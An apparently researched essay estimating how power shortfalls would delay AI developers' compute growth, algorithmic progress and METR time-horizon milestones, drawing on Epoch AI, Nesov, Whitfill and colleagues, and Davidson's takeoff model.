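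The usual statistics can't show whether power or the supply of chips is the limit. Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW for the world's AI chips is the number sold multiplied by their rated power and by 2.5 for other equipment and cooling. It would be the same if a third of the chips were in warehouses. Rental prices don't help either, because customers rent chips that already have power, and a shortage of either chips or power makes those more expensive.

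The price of chips sold without power would be better evidence of whether power or chips set the limit. Used chips should be cheap and buildings with a grid connection expensive if power is short, and the opposite should hold if chips are short. How operators treat their H100s is also evidence. An operator with spare power keeps old chips running as long as they earn more than their electricity costs, while one short of power removes working H100s to free power for newer chips.

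## Converting lost compute into lost time

When power limits a developer, the developer has less compute on a given date than it planned. How long it takes to reach the planned amount depends on how fast its compute is growing. A developer that quadruples its compute every year doubles it every six months, so losing half of its planned compute would set it back only six months.

### The delay formula

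Suppose a developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and a shortage leaves it with k times less than it planned. It reaches the planned amount once growth has multiplied its compute by k. If that takes d years, then gᵈ = k, which gives

delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. A developer with 20% too little compute has 0.8 of what it planned, so k is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. With 50% too little, k is 2. The table applies the formula to several of Epoch AI's growth rates.

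| What is growing | Growth per year | Delay with 20% too little | Delay with 50% too little |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's compute, 2025 estimate from spending | 2.2-fold | 3.4 months | 10.5 months |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 estimate from power | 4-fold | 1.9 months | 6 months |
| Largest training runs, 2024 estimate | 4-fold | 1.9 months | 6 months |
| Largest training runs, 2026 estimate | 5-fold | 1.7 months | 5.2 months |
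| World's AI compute, 2026 estimate | 2.6-fold | 2.8 months | 8.7 months |
| World's capacity to run AI agents, 2026 estimate | 4.6-fold | 1.8 months | 5.5 months |

Because of the logarithm, very large losses cause shorter delays than one might expect. If compute grows fourfold a year, losing 90% of the planned compute causes a 20-month delay, only about three times the delay from losing half. The formula covers only the wait for compute and leaves out the slower progress in algorithms that a shortage also causes.

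### Which growth rate to use

The right rate depends on the milestone. The rate for training runs is best for estimating when a developer can train a model of a certain size. The rate for a developer's whole stock of compute is better for estimating when it will have enough for a certain amount of research, since most research compute goes to experiments. The world rate suits the industry as a whole. The last two rows of the table come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reports that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than the underlying compute. A shortage of capacity for serving agents would therefore end sooner than a shortage of chips for training.

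The 2.2-fold rate for OpenAI is out of date. Epoch AI derived it from the company's spending on compute, which was around $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. Spending understates the growth because a dollar buys more computation each year. Using the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, Epoch AI now estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, a 17-fold increase over the two years. As a check, Epoch AI also converted OpenAI's cloud spending into chips at the rental prices of the time, which gives about 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later, or 3.2-fold growth. At these rates, losing half its compute would have set OpenAI back six or seven months instead of ten and a half.

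These rates are all historical, but the delay depends on how fast a developer's compute grows after the shortage begins. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI takes 12 GW as an example, which would mean power grows 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. If newer chips keep raising that multiple by about a third, compute would grow 3.3-fold a year, and losing half of it would set the developer back seven months.

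The growth rate of training compute may fall too. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, put it at fourfold a year, and the newer estimate is fivefold. Part of that growth came from longer runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and expects this to end around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months, the longest it considers worthwhile. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would drop to 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster, which is hard for a developer short of power.

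Even when a loss is stated as a share of power, the delay depends on how fast compute grows. With the same mix of chips, 20% less power means 20% less compute. But OpenAI's compute has grown faster than its power, so it would take the company 1.9 months to get back to its planned compute and 2.4 months to get back to its planned power.

### Three shapes of shortfall

The formula gives the delay at one moment. Later delays depend on whether the developer closes the gap, keeps it or falls further behind. Suppose a developer has 1 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2027 and plans to quadruple its compute every year, but has 20% less than planned a year later. The table shows three ways this could continue, with compute in millions of H100-equivalents. Each delay is how late the developer reaches the amount it planned for that date.

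| Start of year | Plan | Slip, later made up | Delay | Lasting gap | Delay | Lower growth | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2028 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.7 months | 3.2 | 1.9 months | 3.2 | 2.3 months |
| 2029 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 12.8 | 1.9 months | 10.2 | 4.6 months |
| 2030 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 51.2 | 1.9 months | 32.8 | 6.9 months |

A developer that falls behind on compute could catch up by 2029 if, for example, one large site is connected late but its chips are already in storage. To catch up, the developer has to grow its compute fivefold during 2028 instead of fourfold, which is harder if the whole country is short of power. Even then, it can't make up for the experiments it missed while it was behind, so a research milestone can still come late.

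With a lasting gap, the developer always has 20% less compute than it planned, but its compute grows at the normal rate. The gap in chips grows from 0.8 million to 12.8 million, while the delay stays at 1.9 months. A growing shortfall in gigawatts therefore doesn't necessarily mean a growing delay. In Morgan Stanley's September forecast, the cumulative US shortfall roughly doubles between 2028 and 2029, but the delay would grow only if the missing share of total compute also grew.

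Longer waits for a grid connection can set a developer back by a constant amount of time. If every site opens six months late, the developer's compute at any date is what it had planned to have six months earlier. If planned compute grows fourfold a year, this is only half the planned amount for that date, a severe shortfall, but the delay stays at six months.

Lower growth is the most damaging. In the example, the developer's compute grows 3.2-fold a year instead of fourfold, and it loses another 2.3 months every year. If growth falls from g to h, the delay for an amount planned t years ahead is

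delay in years = t × (ln g ÷ ln h − 1)

If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, the developer would fall one year further behind for every year of its plan, so it would need six years to reach what it had planned for the third. The delay grows this way if connection times keep getting longer, for instance because each new site is larger than the last and takes longer to build.

### Why bigger projects take longer

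That is roughly what Epoch AI predicted for AI compute in 2025. It argues that investors don't know how much revenue a thousandfold increase in compute would bring and are unlikely to pay for it all at once. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch expects investors to pay for a smaller increase, perhaps tenfold, wait until the resulting models are on sale, and then decide whether to continue.

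Each of these rounds takes longer as the sums grow. Epoch defines lead time as the time from planning a project to releasing the resulting model. Small developers can rent chips within days, while the largest future projects would need new chip factories, or fabs.

| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years | Google Cloud takes reservations at a few hours' to a few days' notice |
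| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years | Meta needed 6 months to add 10,000 chips |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years | xAI built Colossus in 122 days, an exception |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | The largest US power plants took 2–6 years |
| Upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years | Equipment takes 12–18 months to arrive |
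| Building a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years | About 3 years of construction for TSMC in Arizona, plus permits |

A straight line fitted to these rows adds about a year of lead time for each tenfold increase in investment. Epoch applied this to OpenAI, which it thought had over $15 billion worth of compute. If that grew 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

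Five years is longer than the rule seems to imply. A 67-fold increase, from $15 billion to $1 trillion, adds less than two years to the final project's lead time. The rest probably comes from adding up the waits in successive rounds of investment. If each round multiplies compute by 2.2 and rounds initially take a year, the extra waits total roughly four to six years. With tenfold rounds, they total two or three years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much investors commit at a time, for which Epoch gives no estimate beyond the tenfold illustration.

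Epoch was unsure of its estimate and thought it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only 4 months "instead of 8 months", although the rest of the essay uses a year. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and governments could pay for construction in advance if they saw AI as urgent. Investors might also learn to predict revenue from benchmarks instead of waiting for each model to go on sale. Epoch still expected a slowdown, and said it might have missed other delays, such as the time needed to train workers.

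Sites have so far been built faster than this argument suggests. Epoch AI reports that gigawatt sites now take about 2.1 years to build, with a range of 1 to 3.6 years among the sites it tracks. Both figures are in line with the table. The essay expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana only in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch now projects that the site, which is still unfinished, will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

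Spending growth has also sped up. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025, which was only 2.4 times what it spent in 2024. The $15 billion starting point also looks low. At Epoch's later estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 would have cost about $70 billion, and 12 GW would cost about $460 billion. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW by the end of 2027, it will need to slightly more than double its compute to have a trillion dollars' worth.

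The best evidence for a slowdown comes from the largest single sites. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. If that trend continued, the record would reach about 6.5 million by January 2028, so Hyperion's 3.7 million would be six months behind. But Epoch can only list sites it has found, and a developer as fast as xAI could still start and finish a larger one by then.

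Across the industry, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. The drop from sixfold growth came before the essay and followed a surge in orders after ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about lead times.

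### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

A second argument for slower growth depends on how much money is available. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a LessWrong essay, compares three systems for training frontier models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s, and OpenAI's site in Abilene was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026. From the first system to the third, computing power grows about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

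Most of that growth came from higher spending. The 2024 systems cost $4–5 billion each and Abilene $22–28 billion, so the cost grew 2.35-fold a year. The rest came from a rise in computation per dollar of about 1.4-fold a year. If costs kept rising at the same rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 system barely plausible, and the 2030 system out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

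Once spending stops rising, training compute grows only through improvements in price, and its growth falls from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calls this 3.7 times slower because any given increase in compute takes 3.7 times as long. Training compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. He argues that the second increase would also improve models less, because developers will have run out of natural text to train on.

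In the replies, another reader estimates faster growth from chip supply. If chip production grows 1.3-fold a year and each chip improves 1.2-fold, compute grows about 1.56-fold. Nesov accepts roughly this rate, since AI companies would still get gradually richer, and moves the end of the second 2,000-fold increase to about 2045. Growth would then be about three times slower than before, which explains the range of three to four. Nesov calculates that lower profit margins at Nvidia could cut the cost of a training system by 60% at most, which would save only 2.8 years because it happens once.

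The estimate could also be too optimistic. A different reader points out that better chips require research, which chip companies pay for out of sales. If sales stop growing, chips may improve more slowly. So far, though, improvement has sped up. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate the second 2,000-fold increase would take 19 years instead of 22 or 23.

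The date of the slowdown depends on revenue. In the replies, Nesov suggests, based on today's technology giants, that a moderately useful AI product could earn about $100 billion a year, too little to fund a trillion-dollar system. Anthropic was reportedly approaching $45 billion in annualized revenue by May 2026, up from $9 billion at the start of the year. Another year of growth near that rate would take it well past $100 billion. Epoch AI nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion about the years after 2027. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, keeping up fourfold growth would require an investment of perhaps $1 trillion to more than double each year, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop, because even constant spending adds compute for years.

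In a later essay, *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, Nesov puts more weight on physical limits. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) He still expects growth to slow from 2028, but now because of shortages of skilled workers and of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. He expects a stronger slowdown around 2032, when operators begin to retire old chips almost as fast as they install new ones. If production stayed constant and every chip lasted five years, the stock would stop growing after five years. A reader objects that chipmakers will foresee the shortage and expand in time. Nesov answers that new factories would not be enough, because the supply of printing machines is the tighter limit.

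### How much of this is due to power

Nesov's slowdown would happen even with unlimited electricity. His 2028 system would need about 5 GW, and in the replies he says 2 GW is more likely that year because companies had said little about 5 GW sites. That might partly reflect the difficulty of getting power, but he doesn't say so, and his growth rates don't depend on it.

Power has a larger but still minor role in Epoch's argument. A power plant appears in one row of the table, next to a very large data center that takes about as long to build, so removing the power plant would change almost nothing. Removing the new fab would reduce the extra lead time from a year to about nine months per tenfold increase. However, Epoch chose the low end of the 2–6 years that large power plants have taken, because it expected demand from AI to overcome some of the obstacles. If connections for large sites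 regularly took the seven years that CSIS reports for Northern Virginia, power would become the longest wait in the table.

Whether long waits slow growth also depends on investors' confidence. If investors were sure of the returns, they could order power plants and fabs years in advance, and compute could keep growing at the old rate. In Epoch's argument, the waits slow growth because investors don't commit to the next round of investment until they have seen the results of the last one.

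Neither the five years in Epoch's forecast nor the decades in Nesov's can be counted as delay from a power shortfall. If money would have run short anyway, growth slows with or without the shortfall, and the delay is only the difference between the two cases. But slower growth makes a given loss of compute take longer to recover. At 1.4-fold growth a year, a developer with 20% too little compute needs 8 months to reach its planned level, compared with 1.9 months at the faster rate, and one with half its planned compute needs more than two years.

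A power shortage would be less likely to last in such a period. Chips become 26–40% more energy-efficient each year, so increasing compute 1.4-fold a year would take at most about 11% more power annually, and the power supply would have time to catch up. A shortage just before spending levels off would cause a longer delay. If a developer is 20% short in 2028 and its investors won't pay for the missing sites in 2029, it would have to make up the loss at the slower rate, and its delay would grow from two months to eight.

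## How slower compute growth slows research

A developer short of power runs fewer experiments, so its algorithms improve more slowly. The delay to its models depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on experiments, and on whether extra research labor, human or AI, can replace those experiments.

### Why better algorithms need more compute

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method will work until they train one model with it and one without it, which takes compute. Tests on small models take less compute but can give the wrong answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that new methods for pretraining, the first stage of training, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. Some improvements therefore seem to help mainly in large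 models, where tests take more compute.

Whitfill and colleagues describe the link between experiments and progress with an equation that economists have used since 1995 for how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

A is again the multiplier for the quality of the algorithms, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the compute a developer uses for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much progress speeds up as E grows. If λ is 1, doubling E doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller, for instance because some experiments duplicate each other. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, each further 10% improvement takes more compute than the last.

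If E stays fixed, the algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. Steady percentage growth requires E to keep rising, and in the long run the equation gives

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

These growth rates are logarithmic, so fourfold growth a year counts as twice the rate of twofold growth. Whitfill et al. use about 0.95 for λ ÷ β, which means algorithms improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows.

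When compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows gradually, because the developer keeps the chips it already has. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that half of the adjustment takes a matter of months. By their equation, if λ is 1, it takes about six months when compute grows fourfold a year and about a year when compute grows twofold. A shortage that ends within a few months would therefore slow algorithmic progress less than the long-run formula implies.

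### From compute growth to time horizons

The time horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute. Its growth rate is therefore the sum of the growth rates of A and C, multiplied by a sensitivity s, the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Replacing the growth of A with the long-run formula gives

growth rate of horizon = s × (growth rate of C + (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E)

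If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, C and E both grow at the same rate as the total:

growth rate of horizon = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

As long as s, λ and β don't change, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. The argument that s is constant is that between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months while OpenAI's research compute also grew at a nearly constant rate. If s had been rising or falling, steady growth in compute would not have produced steady growth in horizons.

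This is weak evidence that compute causes the growth, since any other input that grew steadily over those years would fit just as well. The causal claim comes from the equations. The compute figures are also approximate, because converting OpenAI's spending into FLOP required guessing which chips it used, their price and how fully it used them.

If the horizon depends only on research compute, a developer reaches a given horizon when it reaches a given amount of compute, so a delay in compute delays the horizon by the same number of months. The delay formulas from the previous section therefore apply. Slower algorithmic progress makes the developer's models worse on a given date but doesn't add to the delay. Suppose a developer's compute grows fourfold a year but stays 20% below plan, which puts it 1.9 months behind. Its algorithms fall behind too, leaving its effective compute about 35%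 below plan. But effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, so the delay is still 1.9 months.

A developer can reduce the effect by protecting its training runs. Suppose its research compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, but the compute for its training runs, which starts at a tenth of the total, still quadruples. Horizon growth would slow by about 28% in the first year instead of 50%. After a little over three years, the training runs would need all of the research compute.

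### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant by looking at two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The researchers mostly estimated time horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. They also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

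If s is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with the same slope for every model family. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level (R² = 0.906). The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta used the same training text for all its Llama models, which left the largest one with too little data for its size. Replacing actual compute with the amount an efficiently balanced run would have needed raised the R² to 0.949.

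The slope gives an s of about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Combined with the 0.95 for algorithms, this implies horizons grow about 0.9 times as fast as research compute. That is close to the finding for OpenAI, where the two grew at nearly the same rate.

The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute but only two model families, and the researchers don't consider it decisive. It tests only the link from training compute to horizons, because the algorithms within each family are the same. The more disputed claim, that algorithms improve in proportion to experimental compute, remains untested. The researchers also used the slope to estimate past algorithmic progress and got 3.5-fold a year, near an earlier estimate of threefold. But their 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the agreement means little.

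### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plan

To forecast horizons, the researchers used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would grow at the rate in the plan's last year. Under this plan, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028, then more slowly.

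| Milestone | Returns to training compute | Delay compared with the old trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | Constant | 2 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | Diminishing | 7 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | Constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | Constant | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because OpenAI would make more of the progress toward them after 2028, when compute growth is slow. The 80% time horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more progress to reach the same length.

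To account for the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data, the researchers made a version with diminishing returns, in which s falls as compute rises. This improved the fit to an R² of 0.972. Reaching a one-week horizon then takes more compute, which OpenAI would have to add in the years when its compute grows slowly. The researchers treat the forecast with constant returns as a lower bound if returns diminish and an upper bound if returns increase. This small change in the curve adds five years to the delay, so long-range forecasts of this kind are sensitive to the curve's exact shape.

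Like Nesov's slowdown, these delays don't measure the effect of a power shortage, because compute growth would slow under OpenAI's plan even with plentiful electricity.

### Adding researchers to the model

In an appendix, the researchers added staff as a second input to algorithmic progress and assumed that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found. Halving compute growth then slows horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

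They point out that the original 50% would still be right if hiring slowed along with compute, which is plausible when investors cut back. A developer that lacks only power can keep hiring, so the version that includes labor suits a power shortage better.

The appendix gives labor about two thirds of the weight and compute one third, citing Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. But a summary of that essay on the Effective Altruism Forum gives compute two thirds. The appendix probably has the weights reversed, because the growth rates in the summary reproduce the value of 0.95 for λ ÷ β only if compute has the larger weight. Swapping the weights makes little difference. With compute growing about 3.7-fold a year, as in the summary, halving its growth slows the growth of horizons by 43% if labor has the larger weight and by 47% if compute does.

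### Whether AI labor can replace experiments

Labs can't hire people fast enough to make up for much missing compute, but AI labor might grow fast enough. More researchers, human or AI, could design experiments more carefully, or learn from small experiments what would otherwise take a large one. But they would eventually have to test even good ideas at scale. AI labor also runs on chips, so a power shortage limits it too.

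The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labor can replace compute. If it is above 1, the replacement is fairly easy. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits progress no matter how much labor the developer adds. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated it at 2.58 from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute became cheaper relative to wages, these firms shifted strongly toward compute, as expected if they could easily swap one for the other.

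The two economists then assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all. The result reversed because models grew faster than the price of a FLOP fell, so near-frontier experiments became more expensive.

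Neither estimate is reliable. The study had only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. In Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, experiments and other research cost about nine times as much as final training runs. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

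AI labor could make a large difference even if the elasticity is below 1. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, shows that with an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited AI labor would speed up software progress about 30-fold before the lack of compute stopped further gains. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights, the limit would be only about twofold. Compute is a bottleneck at both values, but the consequences for a developer that loses power are very different.

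### Evidence from 2026

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly measured how much experimental compute a good AI researcher saves. They gave 20 models eight research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 for up to 40 hours. They recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best attempt as the standard.

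The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the experts for the same result, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the same were true of frontier research, better-designed experiments would make up in three months for the loss of half a developer's experimental compute. Slower compute growth would also matter less. If experiments became 16 times as efficient each year and compute grew fourfold, effective compute would double six times a year. If compute grew only twofold, effective compute would still double five times.

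There are good reasons to doubt that the trend carries over. The problems could be scored quickly and clearly, and when the researchers withheld the scoring method on four of them, the compute advantage of the two models they tested fell by roughly half. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of compute, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. The researchers had an AI model classify 540 submissions, and it found no newly invented components. The models seem to save compute mostly by tuning and combining known methods, which may not help with ideas that need a large training run to test.

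Results on judgment support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest evaluations in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful.

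Weak research agents gain little from more compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested OpenAI's agent Codex on eight H100s and on slower chips. An automated reviewer gave Codex's papers an average score of 4.26 with the H100s and 4.51 with the slower chips. Poor experiment design limited Codex, so compute may still matter at a frontier developer, where skilled people choose the experiments.

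The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The team found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If that is right, progress no longer depends on compute growth alone, and halving that growth would slow progress by less than half.

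Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that training compute is the wrong thing to check, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, and calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once he counts this extra compute. By the same formula, a developer that lost half its research compute would progress 27% more slowly, and would need 76% more labor to compensate.

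His objection is plausible, and the published evidence can't settle it. Lorica notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, but Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. A compute bottleneck would also be hard to detect at a company whose compute is growing quickly.

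Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. If they were even roughly right, a 12-fold gain in labor only doubled progress, as one would expect if experiments were the limiting factor. But the figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so the employees may have overestimated their gains.

Whitfill and his co-authors assume that AI will not keep speeding up its own development without additional compute. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such a runaway would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think the figure is rising. On this rough calculation, the assumption still held in September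 2026, but it may not hold throughout a power shortage.

### The delay from 2026 horizons

The forecast for OpenAI started from a seven-month doubling time, but horizons now grow faster. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days on its older set of tasks. Newsroom America gives four months. Training compute has not sped up nearly as much, so horizons and compute have not grown in proportion recently. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, predicts that horizon growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of compute. If so, part of the recent speedup came from moving compute into reinforcement learning, a shift developers can make only once.

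The best models reached METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement in 2026. One month of work is about 167 hours, so a one-month horizon is 3.4 doublings away. At four months per doubling, reaching it takes 13.5 months. If compute growth halves and horizon growth slows in proportion, reaching it takes 27 months. The table compares this with the delays under other assumptions, in months.

| Assumption | Normal doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Doubling time with half the compute growth | Time to a one-month horizon | Delay |
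| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizons grow in proportion to compute | 4 | 13.5 | 8 | 27 | 13.5 |
| The same, at METR's January rate | 2.9 | 9.9 | 5.8 | 19.8 | 9.9 |
| The same, at the 2019–2025 rate | 7 | 23.7 | 14 | 47.4 | 23.7 |
| Horizon growth slows by 45%, with staff included | 4 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 24.6 | 11.1 |
| Compute drives only the growth at the old seven-month rate | 4 | 13.5 | 5.6 | 18.9 | 5.4 |

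The last row assumes that whatever made horizons grow faster after 2024 would continue during the shortage. That is optimistic if the cause was AI labor or extra compute for experiments, since both need power.

All of these cases involve a severe shortage. If compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold for 27 months, the developer would have about 80% less compute than it had planned. If compute grew 3.2-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a developer that falls 20% short each year, reaching a one-month horizon would take 16 months instead of 13.5.

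The delay also depends on when the shortage begins. If horizons grow at their normal pace from 16 hours in 2026, they will reach one month at 50% reliability by early 2028 at the latest. A slowdown that began in 2028 would hardly delay that milestone, but it would delay a one-month horizon at 80% reliability, as well as longer horizons. AI might also help more with research as horizons grow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

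The starting point of 16 hours is uncertain because METR had few tasks that long. Its estimates can also change a lot when the tasks change. The January update raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. METR's November evaluations include much longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure." If the true horizon was 8 hours when METR measured 16, reaching a one-month horizon takes one more doubling, which adds four months to the normal wait and eight to the wait at half the growth rate.

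Doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The calculation assumes that going from 16 to 167 hours is like the earlier steps, but nobody has established how hard it is.

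Horizons on real work may also be much shorter than on METR's tasks. Naam argues this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. If the 50% horizon on real research were only two hours, for example, a one-month horizon would be 6.4 doublings away. Even if horizons doubled every four months, halving the growth rate would then delay the one-month horizon by more than two years.

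## What compute cuts do in models of automated AI research

The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development without more chips. Other forecasters include it in their models, where AI does more of the research as it improves and so speeds it up. A compute shortage could then cause a longer delay than the formulas so far give, because it also postpones the help that better AI would have given. The delay could also be shorter, if AI can keep research moving on the remaining chips. One way to find out is to run such a model twice, the second time with less compute.

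### Davidson's compute-centric model

Several of these models build on the work of Tom Davidson, whose *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) extended Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. She then assumed that algorithms would improve and training runs would grow at steady rates until developers could meet the requirement.

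Davidson made two large changes. First, spending on research rises in his model as AI becomes more valuable, so progress in both chips and algorithms speeds up instead of staying steady. Second, AI starts to do part of the research before it can do all of it. To model this, he compared AI that could take over 20% of the world's cognitive work, by economic value, with AI that could take over all of it. His best guess was that the second would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to train. In his full report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, he considered anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

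The time between these two levels of AI depends on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson estimated it in several ways.

| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% |
| --- | --- |
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with help from AI | 5 |
| Median over many random draws of the inputs | 3 |

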